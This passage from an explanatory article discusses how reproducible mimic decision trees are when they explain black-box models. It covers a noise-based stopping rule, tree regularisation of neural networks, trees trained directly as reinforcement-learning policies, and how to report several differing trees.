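They also prove an upper bound on the test's next sample size. The bound grows with the square of the number of candidates and is very loose. With 100 candidates, 1,000 initial inputs and a tolerance of 5%, it is almost two billion inputs. But the practical advice they draw from it, to limit the tree's depth before trying to stabilise it, is sound. Limiting the depth reduces fidelity if the black box is too complex for a shallow tree.

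The number of candidates matters less for trees than for formulas. Ten candidate trees gave good results, but symbolic regression needed at least 10,000 candidate formulas because its search easily gets stuck.

### When to stop splitting

A split can be reproducible and still reflect only noise. Suppose the hospital's forest gives slightly higher risks to patients aged 43 than to other patients in their forties, because of a few unusual records in its training data. With enough artificial patients, this pattern will appear in every run because the forest does not change, but a forest trained on other patients would not have it.

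Zhou, Zhou and Hooker therefore add a stopping rule, which tests whether the forest's predictions within a node differ by more than the uncertainty in those predictions. A random forest can provide the uncertainty estimate this rule needs because each tree learns from a different subsample of the data, and the variation between trees shows how much the predictions depend on individual records.

At each node, the procedure draws $m = 10$ artificial inputs and collects the forest's predictions for them in a vector $\hat\mu$, with an estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. Let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the average from each prediction. The test statistic is

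$$t = (C\hat\mu)^T\,(C\hat\Sigma C)^{-1}\,(C\hat\mu)$$

A large $t$ means that the predictions vary more than chance would explain. The procedure converts $t$ into a p-value, repeats this for ten sets of inputs and averages the p-values. A high average suggests that any further split would only describe noise. (Strictly speaking, $C\hat\Sigma C$ has no inverse, because subtracting the average removes one dimension. A generalised inverse with $m-1$ degrees of freedom solves this, whereas the preprint uses $m$.)

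They tested the rule on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 records, each with only one real split, and trained a forest of 10,000 trees on each dataset. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule allowed the real split in 497 cases and never allowed another split below it.

That is a good result, but it suggests that the rule is too strict. A test with a true 5% error rate would have allowed a false split at about 50 of the 1,000 nodes below the real splits. Averaging the p-values pulls them towards the middle, which makes very low values rare, so the rule could miss weak but real patterns.

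The rule had little effect in the two case studies because the trees reached their maximum depth before the p-values became large. Every split in the depression tree had a p-value below 0.00001. The highest p-value in the reoffending tree was 0.06, at a node with 2,006 defendants.

The node that splits on race has a p-value of 0.015. This test shows only that the forest's predictions vary among the 918 defendants at that node, not that the forest uses race. The split test checks whether race explains this variation better than age or previous offences, but the preprint does not report whether this split passed that test or reached the cap.

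#### Variation from retraining the black box

The stopping rule accounts for uncertainty in the forest, but the choice of split does not, as Zhou, Zhou and Hooker acknowledge. To include this uncertainty, the split test would have to allow for correlation between the forest's predictions for different inputs. A forest that overestimates the risk for one 60-year-old smoker probably overestimates it for others too, so drawing more artificial smokers does not average that error away.

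Zhou, Xu and Hooker also leave out this source of variation and add that each type of black box would need its own method. A tree that passes either test is therefore a reproducible description of one trained model.

### Training the black box to be easy to mimic

If the analyst also controls how the black box is trained, there is another option. Wu and colleagues train a neural network so that a small tree can describe it, which they call tree regularisation. The network minimises

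$$\text{prediction errors} + \lambda\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the average number of questions that a mimic tree of the network asks per input. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the network to behave like a small tree.

Training a network requires gradients, but $\Omega$ has no usable ones, because a tiny change in the network's weights either leaves the tree unchanged or changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small second network to estimate $\Omega$ from the first network's weights, and use the gradient of this estimate.

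The seven of ten trees that matched, mentioned earlier, came from strongly regularised networks on a synthetic task. The other three were similar, often with a few extra branches. With very weak regularisation ($\lambda = 0.01$), the trees varied widely in size and shape. Part of the improvement may be due to size, since small trees have fewer ways to differ.

Regularisation that is too strong reduces accuracy. These are the results for one type of network on the synthetic task. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

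| $\lambda$ | AUC | Average questions per input |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.934 | 37.1 |
| 7,000 | 0.944 | 22.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.906 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.828 | 3.4 |

Some regularisation slightly improved the predictions here. On hospital data, predictions began to worsen at weaker regularisation. For predicting whether patients with sepsis would need mechanical ventilation, the AUC fell from 0.878 without regularisation to 0.834 at $\lambda = 2{,}000$ and 0.657 at $\lambda = 7{,}000$.

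The trees still did not match the networks perfectly, with fidelity between 81% and 93% depending on the task. Each pass through the speech data took only about 4% longer on average, because Wu and colleagues updated the second network just once every 25 passes.

The main limitation of tree regularisation is that it changes the black box itself. If a hospital already uses a network and wants to know why it classed last year's patients as high risk, a tree that describes a newly trained, regularised network would not explain those classifications. Tree regularisation makes sense for a model not yet deployed, provided its accuracy is still good enough.

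### Training the tree directly

Ding and colleagues go further and advise against using imitation trees to explain agents trained by trial and error, because discretisation lowers fidelity and the trees differ from run to run. They prefer to train a tree directly from rewards as the agent's policy, the rule that chooses an action in each situation. There is then no separate black box to explain.

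This removes the problem of fidelity, because the tree makes the decisions itself, as the depression-screening tree does in a clinic.

The approach also worked reasonably well. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees, cascading trees and neural networks on CartPole, LunarLander and a third task, MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The cascading trees generally learned faster than the soft trees and reached higher rewards. They did not always learn as fast as the neural networks, which had at least six times as many parameters on CartPole and LunarLander. On CartPole, one cascading tree learned a rule close to the known simple formula.

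Their argument is weaker on stability. They measured the distance between trees only for imitators. For directly trained trees, the main text shows reward curves from three runs per setting but doesn't compare the trees' weights, structures or feature importances, so it gives no evidence that direct training leads to more similar trees. Direct training could well lead to less similar ones, because each agent also explores the task differently and so learns from different experiences.

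This matters little to someone who only wants to understand one particular agent, but it does affect claims about the task, such as "a good landing depends mainly on the angle", because another equally successful tree might lead to a different conclusion.

The trees that Ding and colleagues interpret in the main text are also discretised versions. If the agent acts with the original soft splits, the discretised tree only approximates the agent, so it needs a fidelity check like any other mimic model. Like tree regularisation, direct training cannot explain a black box that is already in use.

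### Reporting several trees

If the runs still disagree after the analyst has drawn as many inputs as the budget allows, it is more honest to report several trees, with each tree's fidelity and the share of runs that produced it. Publishing only one tree would hide the disagreement, and averaging the predictions of all the trees would produce another unreadable forest.

The analyst should first merge trees that are equivalent or that form the same groups. In the breast-screening example, this reduces four trees to two, which together cover 91% of runs. The analyst could then report a single tree, noting that one of its age questions varies and that the order of the first two questions doesn't matter.

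How many trees to report depends on how the runs are distributed among the different trees. For the depression questionnaire, the three most common trees cover 95 of 100 runs, so a reader could reasonably look at all three. For the red wine data in the same study, the top three cover only 44, and there are 26 different trees, too many to expect a reader to study. The analyst could instead cut all the trees off after the first two or three levels, where they usually agree more, and check how much fidelity this loses.

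Analysts can also report individual statements instead of whole trees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker leave how to present variation in tree structures to future work, but many readers have a specific question that can be answered without the full structure. For the reoffending forest, an analyst could report the share of runs in which race appears anywhere in the tree, along with the number of defendants who reach those splits.
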